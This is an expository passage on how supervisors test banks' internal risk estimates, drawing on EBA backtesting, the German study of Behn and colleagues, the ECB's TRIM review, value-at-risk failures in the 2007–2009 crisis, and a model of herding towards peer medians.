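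The width of the range also doesn't show which end moved. Banks now hold more capital against the same loans if low estimates rose, and less if high estimates fell. Article 78 obliges supervisors to correct only underestimation, which should push low estimates up. But a bank with high estimates can hold less capital by moving them towards the median, and can point to its peers as justification.

Even if the EBA's explanation is right, convergence of this kind can spread an error. If a common rule led every bank to calculate its PDs from too few bad years, the estimates could become more consistent but also too low. The herding clause would not prevent this, because it restricts corrective action against individual banks, while the common methods come from general rules and guidelines.

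### Comparing the estimates with defaults

The EBA's June 2026 report also compares average PDs with average default rates over ten years. On average, the PDs were higher in every class of loans, but they followed risk only loosely. When the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their long-run default rates, average PDs generally rose with default rates, though the groups' PDs overlapped widely. For corporate loans, the two groups with the lowest default rates had similar PDs.

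In an EBA staff paper of April 2026, Casellina and colleagues more formally tested the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 banks. The paper gives their own views, not the EBA's. They found that PDs averaged 1.5 times the default rates, which is evidence against industry-wide optimism in these estimates. That finding depends entirely on records of defaults.

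| Year | Average PD | Default rate | PD divided by default rate | Loans failing the test if defaults are independent | Loans failing if defaults are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.4 | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4 | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.9 | 10.0% | 5.5% |
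| 2022 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.7 | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 12.1% | 0.0% |

The last two columns show the share of lending for which defaults were too frequent for the bank's PD to be plausible. Casellina and colleagues separately tested each rating grade, which is a group of borrowers to whom a bank assigns similar PDs. In a grade with 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, for example, the bank expects ten defaults in a year. If the borrowers default independently, the chance of more than 15 defaults is only about 5%, so the test rejects the PD when the default rate exceeds 7.5%.

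Borrowers do not default independently, because a weak economy hurts many of them at once. The paper models this with an asset correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' finances move together. An asset correlation of 5% raises the limit for the same grade from 7.5% to 10%. Bad years also tend to follow bad years, a pattern called serial correlation. A serial correlation of 80% raises the limit further, to 13.5%. A default rate of 12% would therefore pass the test only with this serial correlation.

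These assumptions explain the gap between the paper's two main results. The share of failing loans is 16.7% under the simpler test, but falls to 2.9–3.5% with asset correlations of 5–10% and a serial correlation of 80%. Casellina and colleagues treat 16.7% as an upper bound because the simpler test rejects too many sound models. In their simulations with an asset correlation of 5%, it rejected correct default probabilities up to 36.8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

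The upper bound is cautious in other ways too. A grade counts as a failure even if the bank's other grades make up for it, and a near miss counts the same as a large error. One grade with about €29 billion of loans failed because its PD was 1.54% and its default rate was 1.75%. A PD of about 1.58% would have passed.

Correcting most of the failures would also have little effect on banks' capital. If the banks had raised every failing PD to the lowest value that passes the test, their combined ratio of Tier 1 capital (the highest-quality capital) to risk-weighted assets would have fallen by about 0.10 percentage points from 15.7%. With an asset correlation of 5% and a serial correlation of 80%, it would have fallen by about 0.04 points. The failures varied widely between banks. Even under the stricter assumption of independent defaults, a fifth of the banks had almost no failures, while at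 three banks the PDs for more than half of the lending failed. At the worst affected bank, correcting the PDs would have cut the ratio by nearly 1.4 points on average. This variation suggests problems at particular banks more than a bias common to all of them.

Banks' accounts also suggest that the PDs used for capital are cautious. At the median bank, the accounting PD was 63% of the PD used for capital for home loans and about 80% for corporate loans. The EBA attributes this partly to the minimums and safety margins in the capital rules. This comparison is weaker evidence than defaults, because both estimates come from the same bank, and at about a quarter of banks the accounting PD was higher.

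### What eight years of defaults can show

Casellina and colleagues took the correlations from earlier studies because their own data covered only eight years, too short a period to estimate them. Their data suggest a serial correlation of about 40%, half the value they used to get the result of roughly 3%. With a serial correlation of 40%, the share of failing loans is 5.5% if the asset correlation is 5%, and 11.1% if it is 1%. The result of roughly 3% therefore depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the sample.

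Allowing for more correlation prevents false alarms by tolerating more defaults, but it also means that more PDs that are too low will pass. A pass shows that a grade's PD is compatible with the defaults that occurred, but not that the PD is right.

Another test in the paper covers all eight years together. A grade fails if its second-highest yearly default rate is higher than would be likely if its PD were correct. Grades holding 16.1% of lending failed, including some with low PDs that had passed the yearly test. This figure is probably too high as well, because the test allows for asset correlation but not for serial correlation. In simulations with a serial correlation of 40%, it rejected about 11% of correct PDs instead of the intended 5%.

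During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments guaranteed loans and many borrowers could postpone payments. Default rates fell to 1.1% in 2021 and 2022, and the ratio of PDs to default rates reached its highest levels. Casellina and colleagues suggest that the end of this support may explain why somewhat more loans failed the simpler test in 2023 and 2024. The support probably made banks' PDs look more cautious than they were, but it does not account for the whole margin, because PDs were still 1.2 to 1.4 times the default rates in the other six years.

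A more serious limit is that the sample does not include a deep financial crisis like that of 2008. Years that resemble one another also add little information about the long-run average. By the standard formula for correlated observations, eight years with a serial correlation of 80% carry about as much information about average economic conditions as 1.7 independent years. With a correlation of 40%, they carry about as much as 3.9 independent years. Adding more banks would not help much, because their data would cover the same eight years.

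PDs in the sample averaged about 2.1% and default rates about 1.4%, but the missing bad years could account for almost all of the banks' apparent caution. If one year in six had a default rate of 5% and the other five stayed at 1.4%, the long-run average would be 2.0%. The 5% is only an illustration, but PDs can be well above the default rates of a fairly calm period without being far above the long-run average. Records of German loans offer a separate check on reported PDs.

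The staff paper covers only small and medium-sized companies, and the margin may be shrinking elsewhere. The EBA reports that default rates on most types of household and small-business lending have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs. Some lag is normal because PDs are based on long-run averages, which change slowly. Still, the EBA sees the faster rise in default rates as a possible sign that PDs are becoming less cautious, and it wants supervisors to check that the averages reflect the likely range of good and bad years.

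## What loan defaults revealed about German banks' estimates

From 2008 to 2012, the internal models of 45 German banks implied that about 1.8% of their loans to companies would default within a year, but 2.6% did. For company loans whose capital requirements did not yet depend on internal models, the same banks' estimates of default probability were higher than the actual default rate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report this contrast in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022) and conclude that banks systematically underreported risk where doing so saved capital.

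### A gradual move to internal models

Germany introduced the Basel II rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose internal models. These banks were mostly large and held about half of the loans. The others kept the standardised approach, which gave nearly all unsecured company loans a risk weight of 100%.

A bank that chose internal models could not switch all its loans at once. It divided them into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, and gave its supervisor a plan for moving them within five years. Before a portfolio could move, the supervisor had to approve the models for it, and the bank had to show that it had used those models internally for at least three years. Some portfolios had to wait for more data, and supervisors could not examine every model at the same time. The whole portfolio then moved permanently, so a bank could not pick out individual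 loans.

So for several years, the same bank had loans under both sets of rules. It reported probabilities of default (PDs) for both, because supervisors needed them to approve the models, but a low PD reduced the capital it had to hold only in the portfolios that had moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using the credit register of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which covers loans of €1.5 million or more.

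| Year | Internal models: PD | Default rate | Interest rate | Standardised approach: PD | Default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 9.68% | 2.65% | 2.57% | 8.76% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 8.58% | 2.92% | 2.48% | 7.86% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 8.57% | 2.64% | 1.73% | 7.50% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 8.62% | 2.39% | 1.88% | 7.49% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 8.32% | 2.37% | 1.93% | 7.48% |

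For loans under internal models, the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were below the actual default rate in every year, and in 2008 they were only half of it. For loans under the standardised approach, PDs roughly matched the default rate in 2008 and exceeded it afterwards.

Behn and colleagues also roughly calculated the effect on capital. For the unsecured part of the internal-model loans, the reported PDs implied required capital of €45.6 billion. Putting actual default rates into the formula raised this to €80.3 billion, an increase of 76%. About €24 billion of the €34.7 billion difference came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. Banks estimated an average PD of 0.06% for those loans, but 0.53% defaulted.

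Sorting loans by their reported PDs exaggerates that last contrast, because the lowest quarter will include many loans whose risk banks underestimated by chance. But chance alone would have put PDs in the highest quarter above the default rate, and defaults there were also 1.2 times as frequent as the PDs implied.

### The same company at two banks

The two groups in the table contain different borrowers, who may have differed in ways that the banks' models missed. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks in the same year, with one loan under internal models and another still under the standardised approach. Both banks were estimating the same chance of default, because loan contracts commonly put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one.

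The estimated probability of default used to calculate required capital was 29% lower than the other bank's estimate for the same company, or 22% lower after allowing for differences between the banks in that year. For a typical company in the study, correcting a gap of this size would raise required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

This peer comparison worked only while the banks had unequal incentives because they were moving to internal models gradually. Once every portfolio had moved, it would show no gap even if every estimated probability of default were still a quarter too low.

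Incentives also differed among loans already under internal models. For the same company in the same year, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a probability of default (PD) about 2% lower. Among loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, PDs were not below default rates on average. The optimism was therefore widespread but not universal, and comparing banks could have revealed part of it.

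When a portfolio moved to internal models, the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) of borrowers already in it did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply cut their existing estimates. Supervisors would easily have noticed if they had. Banks underestimated defaults more in new lending. The shortfall of PDs against defaults was 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and about one point larger in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Loans under the standardised approach showed no significant difference of this kind. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once doing so would raise the capital they had to hold.

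### What interest rates add

The default records show that the PDs were too low, but not whether the banks could have known it. Interest rates are evidence about that, because a bank sets them partly to cover the losses it expects. A bank that believed its own low PDs should have charged these borrowers less, other things being equal. Instead, interest rates averaged 8.8% on loans under internal models and 7.9% on the others. For the same company in the same year, the rate was about one percentage point higher on loans under internal models, or two points higher after allowing for differences between banks. Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew of risks they did not report.

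The inference is reasonable, but it rests on less data than the findings on defaults. The credit register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from loan balances and companies' accounts. They could do this for 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records, and the comparison within companies uses only 1,677.

A bank may also charge a high interest rate for reasons other than a high chance of default. Two loans to the same company default together, so the bank may charge more for one because it expects to lose more on that loan after a default. Final losses were 0.64–0.78 percentage points higher on portfolios under internal models. The interest rates therefore suggest that banks knew these loans were riskier overall, but they are weaker evidence that banks knew the estimated default probabilities in particular were wrong.

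### Could the errors have been honest?

The recession at the start of the period explains part of the shortfall. Models fitted to past data tend to predict too few defaults in a downturn and too many in a recovery. But the German default rate fell steadily after early 2009, and estimated default probabilities under internal models were still too low in 2012. Loans under the standardised approach went through the same recession at the same banks without a similar shortfall.

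The €34.7 billion may nevertheless be too high, because five years that begin with a recession are a poor guide to the long-run average. The EBA staff paper on backtesting has the opposite weakness, since it found cautious PDs in a period without a deep crisis. The difference between the two groups of German loans is more reliable than the exact size of the shortfall, because the state of the economy affected both groups.

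Poor data is a less likely explanation. Banks had to begin with the portfolios where they had the most data, and the models for these portfolios were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Even so, the models' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were too low on average.

Competition could also produce an honest error. Suppose several banks make unbiased but imperfect estimates of a company's risk. The bank with the lowest estimate is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, and the register records only that bank's PD. The recorded PDs would then be too low on average, even if no bank had deliberately lowered its estimates. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but it fits badly with the interest rates, since a bank that wins a loan by underestimating the risk should charge less.

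Another possible cause is that the rules were too rigid. Banks could change their prices freely, but frequent changes to the output of an approved model would attract a supervisor's attention. If rigidity were the cause, banks with more freedom should have made better estimates. But loans from banks allowed to estimate their losses after default as well as PDs had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans from banks that estimated only PDs. The evidence from PDs alone is less clear, because from 2010 the shortfall was larger at the banks with less freedom.

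Behn and colleagues argue that the banks used the discretion the rules gave them to reduce their capital, but do not accuse them of fraud. Supervisors could have missed this because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, often with too few defaults to prove any single model wrong. They also did not see the interest rates. The study pooled the records of 45 banks, which made an error they shared easier to detect.

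### What comparison found in syndicated loans

Two other studies compared PDs more directly, but without default records. Both used syndicated loans on which banks had reported to American regulators.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, used a May 2011 Federal Reserve survey of nine large American banks. The survey covered 659 loans, each rated by at least two of the banks. The median estimated probability of default (PD) was 0.36%. Half of the pairs of estimates for the same loan were within 0.17 percentage points of each other, but more than a tenth differed by over one point. Only three of the eight banks compared with the median bank had PDs that were systematically higher or lower.

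The banks disagreed more consistently about the share of a loan they would lose in a default. Seven of the eight differed systematically from the median bank, ranging from 13 percentage points below it to 17 points above. For identical loans, the bank with the highest loss estimates would have needed about twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because banks vary in how they recover money from troubled borrowers.

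Firestone and Rezende suggest that banks may agree more about default probabilities than about losses because they can check the probabilities against rating agencies' figures, which until recently were not available for losses. The banks would then share any error in those figures.

Plosser and Santos had far more data: quarterly reports from 15 American and foreign banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, while another's were 69% above. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third.

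Loan prices supported this result, as they did in Germany. Among the eight banks with enough loans for the test, those with less capital charged more interest for a given reported probability of default.

A supervisor could use these results to decide which banks to question, but not how much capital the group as a whole should hold. If the borrowers' true risk was twice the median estimate, even the bank whose PDs were 69% above the median would have understated it by about 15%. Plosser and Santos note that their result does not measure how accurately PDs predict default, and Firestone and Rezende say their data cannot show whether the estimates are close to the true values.

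Lenders seem to treat disagreement as a risk. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) found that syndicated loans carried higher interest margins when banks' PDs for the borrower differed more, after controlling for borrower and loan risk. If all the banks underestimate a borrower's PD by the same proportion, the error adds no disagreement that would raise the margin.

### What supervisors found when they inspected the models

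The European Central Bank (ECB) later reviewed asset quality at 25 German banks, including many in the German study, and required them to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans, or 0.5% of those loans. Behn and colleagues found that the increase tended to be larger at banks with more loans under internal models. The correlation was 0.33, which could well be due to chance with so few banks.

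A larger test followed in 2016, when the ECB and national supervisors began the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021) describes its aims as checking whether the models met legal requirements and produced reliable, comparable results. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB announcement reprinted by Finadium. The inspectors were also meant to reduce differences between models that did not reflect differences in risk, but they judged each model against the rules as well as against other banks' models.

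The ECB (2021) reported finding more than 5,000 problems that banks had to correct. Risk-weighted assets for the investigated models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, because the banks held more risk than they had estimated. This lowered the ratio of banks' core capital to their risk-weighted assets by 0.71 percentage points, according to GlobalCapital (2021). Moving every bank to the median would have raised some risk weights and lowered others, with a much smaller net effect.

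The 12% reflects more than shared optimism. According to a May 2021 ECB newsletter, supervisors restricted the use of models both where capital was potentially too low and where the right level was highly uncertain. In most of these cases they multiplied a bank's estimates by a set factor or imposed a minimum value until the bank had repaired its model. Both measures can only raise the estimates, so they would have increased the total even if the banks' errors had been evenly balanced between optimism and caution. Part of the increase was also unrelated to PDs. For example, inspectors found underestimated losses after default, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021).

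## Trading-risk models that failed together in 2007–2009

Supervisors can check a bank's trading model much sooner than its default estimates, because the model makes a forecast every trading day and the bank knows the result a day later. These daily records show that large American banks' models erred together, overstating the risk of trading losses before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and understating it during the crisis.

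### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is the trading loss that a bank should exceed only with a given probability over a given period. If a bank correctly estimates its 99% one-day VaR at $50 million, it will lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days in a 250-day trading year. Each such day is called an exceedance. VaR does not indicate how large the loss will be on those days, so a $51 million loss and a $500 million loss each count as one exceedance.

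Under rules dating from 1996, banks can use their own VaR to calculate the capital they must hold against trading positions. A lower VaR therefore reduces the capital required, as a lower PD does for loans.

The most common method of calculating value at risk (VaR) is historical simulation. The bank takes its current positions, works out what they would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, and ranks the results. With 500 days of history, the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss.

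An accurate VaR should produce exceedances on about 1% of days, and these should not cluster. The bank recalculates VaR every day, so the figure should rise when markets become more dangerous, keeping the chance of another exceedance at 1%. Several exceedances close together suggest that the model is reacting too slowly.

### Before the crisis, VaR was usually too high

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. If the banks' models had been accurate, losses would have exceeded value-at-risk (VaR) about 36 times in 3,640 daily forecasts. They did so only 16 times, and 14 of those were between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses exceeded VaR in 3.6% of the forecasts for those three months,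 but in only two of the other 3,255.

Some of the apparent caution arises because banks' reported trading revenue includes fees, which are nearly always positive, while VaR covers only changes in the value of positions. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average revenue from its daily results, the average exceedance rate rose to nearly 1%. The rates at the three most cautious banks hardly changed, so fees do not explain all of the apparent caution.

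Comparing these six banks with one another would have misled a reviewer. VaR depends on the size of a bank's trading business, so a reviewer has to scale it, for example by dividing it by the standard deviation of daily revenue. Three of the banks had average VaRs of 1.7–1.9 standard deviations, and the other three had 4.4–5.6. The first three would have looked optimistic, but losses exceeded their VaRs on only 0.7% of days, less than the intended 1%. According to Berkowitz and O'Brien, the first three also had more modelling experience and generally more sophisticated models.

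### During the crisis, VaR was too low

O’Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, used data from five large American banks to compare the years before June 2007 with the crisis that followed. They published exceedance rates rather than counts because the end dates of the banks' records are confidential. The table also gives each bank's average VaR divided by the standard deviation of its daily revenue in the same period, calculated from the paper's figures.

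| Bank | VaR in standard deviations, before | Days with an exceedance, before | VaR in standard deviations, crisis | Days with an exceedance, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.3% | 1.9 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.0% | 0.4 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 2.7% |

In a 250-day trading year, the rates before the crisis would mean at most one exceedance at any bank, and the crisis rates would mean between 7 and 25. Every bank had too few exceedances before the crisis and too many during it, so their shared bias changed direction.

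Two Swiss banks reported sudden jumps in exceedances in the third quarter of 2007. UBS had 16 at the 99% level, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Credit Suisse had seven, after two in the first half of the year. A quarter has about 64 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR would have produced fewer than one exceedance on average.

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), the published version of the American study, adds the years after the crisis and finds that banks' VaRs were again too cautious. Historical simulation should produce this result while the crisis days remain in the data.

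The pattern was less uniform internationally. In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran studied seven large international banks and also found that VaRs were too high before and after the crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR too often at some banks, but others still overstated their risk.

### What a peer comparison would have shown

Before the crisis, a reviewer comparing the five American banks would have found little to question. Their scaled VaRs were all between 0.9 and 1.4 times the median, well inside the range allowed by a rule that flags anything below half or above double the median. Bank 5 had the lowest scaled VaR and would have looked the most optimistic, but none of its losses exceeded its VaR.

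During the crisis, the same rule would have flagged banks 2 and 4, whose scaled VaRs were about 0.3 and 0.4 times the median. These banks did have the worst models. But the other three would have passed, even though losses exceeded their VaRs about three to four times as often as intended. Bank 1 would have looked the most cautious because it had the highest scaled VaR of the five, yet losses exceeded its VaR four times as often as intended.

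This calculation favors peer comparison because it uses the volatility of revenue over the whole crisis, which nobody knew at the time. It also uses the banks' actual results, so it is partly a backtest. If a reviewer had compared only the VaRs the banks calculated for a common set of hypothetical positions, the comparison would not have shown whether losses were exceeding the banks' VaRs.

### Why the banks made the same error

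O'Brien and Szerszeń report that the banks' models used between one and five years of market data, about three on average. In June 2007, three years of data went back only to mid-2004, so a typical model's data included no severe crisis. The data were also about a month out of date on average, although some banks may have shortened the delay during the crisis.

Historical simulation adjusts slowly to new market conditions. With 750 days of data, the 99% VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss. The first day of extreme losses raises VaR only to what was previously the seventh-largest loss, and it takes about eight such days before VaR depends entirely on the new conditions. At the four banks with long records, average VaR roughly doubled in the crisis, while the standard deviation of daily revenue rose by a factor of 3 to 16.

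Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation, and a fourth used a version that gave more weight to recent volatility. The similarity of their methods helps explain why they erred in the same direction, but not why some did worse than others. Of the three banks that used the standard method, two were among the three with better results and one was among the two with worse results.

Regulation reinforced the slow adjustment. As Berkowitz and O'Brien note, the rules required VaR to reflect at least one year of market volatility, which ruled out a model that responded mainly to the past few weeks. The backtest in the rules was also one-sided. A bank could face a higher capital requirement for more than four exceedances in 250 days, but no penalty for too few. In *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, a set of slides on the study, Manganelli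 (2001) lists these asymmetric penalties as a further cause of the banks' caution. Banks thus had reason to keep VaR low to save capital, but also to keep it high to pass the backtest. In calm years their VaR was too high, which is evidence that firms with a stake in a low estimate do not always produce one.

The banks also held positions in some of the same markets. In 1998, most of the six banks' poor results came mainly from interest rates. In 2007, the trouble began in mortgage securities. The *UBS Subprime Report* (2008), by the SFBC, the Swiss banking supervisor at the time, covers write-downs on American debt securities, many backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS's own inquiry found that its investment bank had depended on VaR, which proved "inappropriate".

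The banks' slow models probably affected the timing of exceedances more than their common positions did. In O'Brien and Szerszeń's crisis data, the correlation between two banks' daily trading results was never above 0.45 and was often close to zero. Correlations between their VaRs ranged from 0.58 to 0.82, compared with −0.11 to 0.71 before the crisis. They attribute the increase to the banks' common but slow adjustment, which took months. The VaR correlations are between the estimates rather than their errors, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for the number of independent opinions.

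Daily results may understate how much the banks' positions had in common. In the 1998–2000 data, the correlations roughly doubled when Berkowitz and O'Brien measured revenue over five days instead of one. A crisis may reach different markets on different days, and banks have some choice about when to record a loss on assets that rarely trade.

### Were the models biased or just unlucky?

Losses should exceed a 99% VaR about 1% of the time, and a rare shock can produce several of these exceedances without proving the model wrong. Contreras's *Is VAR a useful tool in volatile markets?* describes a dispute on this point after many banks reported a sharp rise in exceedances in 2007 and 2008. O'Brien and Szerszeń's results give the models' defenders some support, since exceedance rates at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1% over their whole study period.

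But that average combines years with almost no exceedances and a crisis with far too many. If a model is accurate, a shock may cause one or a few exceedances before VaR rises to match the new conditions, but it should not cause them for months. For every bank, O’Brien and Szerszeń strongly rejected the hypothesis that exceedances over the whole period were independent of one another. Within the crisis, they found strong evidence of clustering at three banks, weak evidence at a fourth, and none at bank 2, where losses still exceeded VaR on one day in ten.

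Chance is also an implausible explanation for the Swiss figures. If Credit Suisse's VaR had been accurate and exceedances independent, the probability of seven or more in a 64-day quarter would have been about one in 250,000. Under the same assumptions, the probability of UBS's 16 would have been close to zero.

To test whether the banks could have done better, O'Brien and Szerszeń built a GARCH model, which estimates tomorrow's volatility mainly from recent days, using only each bank's past trading results. Its exceedance rates were 0.7–1.1% before the crisis and 2.4–3.4% during it. At the two worst banks, it reduced the crisis rate from 10.0% to 3.4% and from 5.1% to 2.4%. It also removed most of the clustering of exceedances. The banks therefore already had information that would have made their VaRs respond sooner.

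The bad-luck explanation is still partly plausible. At the other three banks, the GARCH model's exceedance rates were similar to those of the banks' own models, and slightly higher at bank 5. None of the alternatives that O'Brien and Szerszeń reported got the exceedance rate down to 1% at any bank during the crisis.

Some researchers are more optimistic about models designed for extreme losses. *Is there a “good” Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) concludes that one such model would have protected banks' trading portfolios. But when O’Brien and Szerszeń tested their version on the banks' actual results, it had exceedance rates of 1.9–4.4%. On this evidence, better models could have avoided the part of the shared error caused by slow adjustment, but not all of it.

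### How regulators responded

Penalties for exceedances, like other uses of backtesting, work even when all banks make the same error. Switzerland applied higher capital multipliers than the international rules did to banks with more than ten exceedances. At the end of 2008, this added 18.0 billion Swiss francs to the risk-weighted assets reported in Credit Suisse's *Form 6-K* (2009), or 45% of the bank's market-risk total under the international rules. Because such a penalty comes only after the losses, it could not have given the bank more capital before the crisis.

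In 2009, regulators adopted interim measures called Basel II.5. IFLR's *PRIMER* describes the weaknesses they addressed. VaR was inadequate in times of high stress, it assumed that a bank could sell its positions within a fixed period, and the existing rules did not capture credit risk in trading positions. One of the new measures was stressed VaR, which a bank calculates for its current positions using data from a year of severe market stress. The bank must hold capital against both this figure and its ordinary VaR.

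Stressed VaR corrects one cause of the shared error by keeping a bad year in the calculation even after a run of calm years. But if many banks choose the same crisis as their bad year, their models will become more alike, and all of them could again underestimate losses in a future crisis that affects different markets.

Regulators also changed the backtest. Under rules that took effect in 2013, banks must exclude fees and similar income from the trading results they compare with VaR. This income had made all the banks' models look more cautious than they were.

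## How comparison can draw firms towards the median

Herding happens when firms move their judgments towards one another for reasons other than new evidence about the risk, such as avoiding a supervisor's questions. It makes firms look more consistent, and if they share a bias, it can also remove the few estimates that were nearly right.

### Why it is safer to be wrong together

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to show that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantive information of their own.

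1. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment. Each may be a good or a poor forecaster, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves.
2. Each manager privately receives a signal about whether the investment will pay. Good forecasters' signals are informative. They also tend to agree, because they reflect the same facts, so good forecasters are sometimes misled together. Poor forecasters' signals are noise.
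3. The first manager follows the signal. The second sees that choice, and may have a signal that conflicts with it.
4. The investment succeeds or fails. Employers then revise their opinion of each manager, based on the result and on whether the two managers agreed.

Some illustrative numbers show why the second manager copies. Suppose that half of all managers are good forecasters, that good forecasters all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and that poor forecasters are right half the time. If employers assume that both managers followed their own signals, they will rate the second manager like this:

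| Second manager's result | Chance that the manager is a good forecaster |
|---|---|
| Right, like the first manager | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, like the first manager | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Two good forecasters never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one manager is poor. If success and failure are equally likely at the outset, a second manager with a conflicting signal has an even chance of being right whether they follow it or copy the first manager. Following the signal leads to an average rating of 33%, while copying leads to about 56%. Once employers realise that the second manager always copies, they will learn nothing from the agreement and leave the rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%, so the manager keeps copying.

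Scharfstein and Stein argued that this result depends on good forecasters having more closely correlated signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding occurs in the model even without that correlation, except in degenerate cases. In the example, uncorrelated signals would leave the second manager exactly undecided, and any slight reason to think the first manager was right would make the second one copy.

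The model describes a choice between investing and not investing, so applying it to risk judgments is an inference. But a bank in a yearly comparison is in a similar position to the second manager. It knows last year's median, and its supervisor will judge its competence partly by how far it is from that median. If every bank reported a PD of 2% and 8% of borrowers default, each can blame an exceptional year, but a bank that reported 1% while the others reported 2% could not.

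### What herding does to a set of estimates

A simple rule describes the movement:

xᵢ = (1 − λ)sᵢ + λm

Here sᵢ is firm i's own view of the risk, m is the median of all the firms' own views, and xᵢ is what firm i reports. The number λ is the strength of the pull towards the median. At λ = 0 every firm reports its own view, and at λ = 1 they all report the median.

The six firms' own views are 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3%, 2.6% and 7.5%, with a median of 2.15%. With λ = 0.5, each firm moves halfway to the median, and they report about 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.4% and 4.8%. The range halves, from 6.0 to 3.0 percentage points. The median stays at 2.15% because firms approach it from both sides without crossing it. The mean falls from 2.95% to 2.55%, so if the true risk is 8%, the average report is further from the truth than the average of the firms' own views.

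A supervisor who tracks the median would see no change, and one who tracks dispersion would see an improvement. The sixth firm's figure is still more than double the median, so the supervisor would flag it again. If the firm moved halfway to the median again, it would report about 3.5% and pass.

Whether the movement does harm depends on the true risk. If the true risk is 2%, the firms' average error falls from 1.2 to 0.6 percentage points, because the sixth firm's estimate was badly wrong and has moved closer to the truth. If it is 8%, the average error rises from 5.1 to 5.5 points.

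The pull towards the median may be stronger on one side than the other. If supervisors question only low estimates, firms below the median have a reason to move up and the others can stay where they are. A high estimate can be costly even if no supervisor questions it, because the bank must hold more capital and may lose business to rivals. If only that cost matters, firms above the median move down. Some AI developers' safety frameworks contain clauses on competitors that address a similar worry about losing business to rivals.

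| Which firms move halfway to the median | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 2.15% | 2.95% |
| All | 3.0 points | 2.15% | 2.55% |
| Only those below it | 5.7 points | 2.19% | 3.05% |
| Only those above it | 3.3 points | 2.11% | 2.45% |

Scrutiny of low estimates raises the mean by 0.1 points, while commercial pressure on high ones lowers it by 0.5, because the sixth firm's estimate is so far above the rest. If most of the outliers were low, scrutiny would have the larger effect. But a pull towards the median cannot raise any estimate above it, so even the strictest scrutiny would leave five of the six firms' estimates at less than a third of a true risk of 8%.

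European banks face both kinds of pressure, from Article 78 on low PDs and from the cost of capital on high ones.

### Why the Federal Reserve withheld its models

A related problem with American stress tests is that banks may copy their supervisor's model. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. In 2026 it tested 32 banks against a scenario in which unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%.

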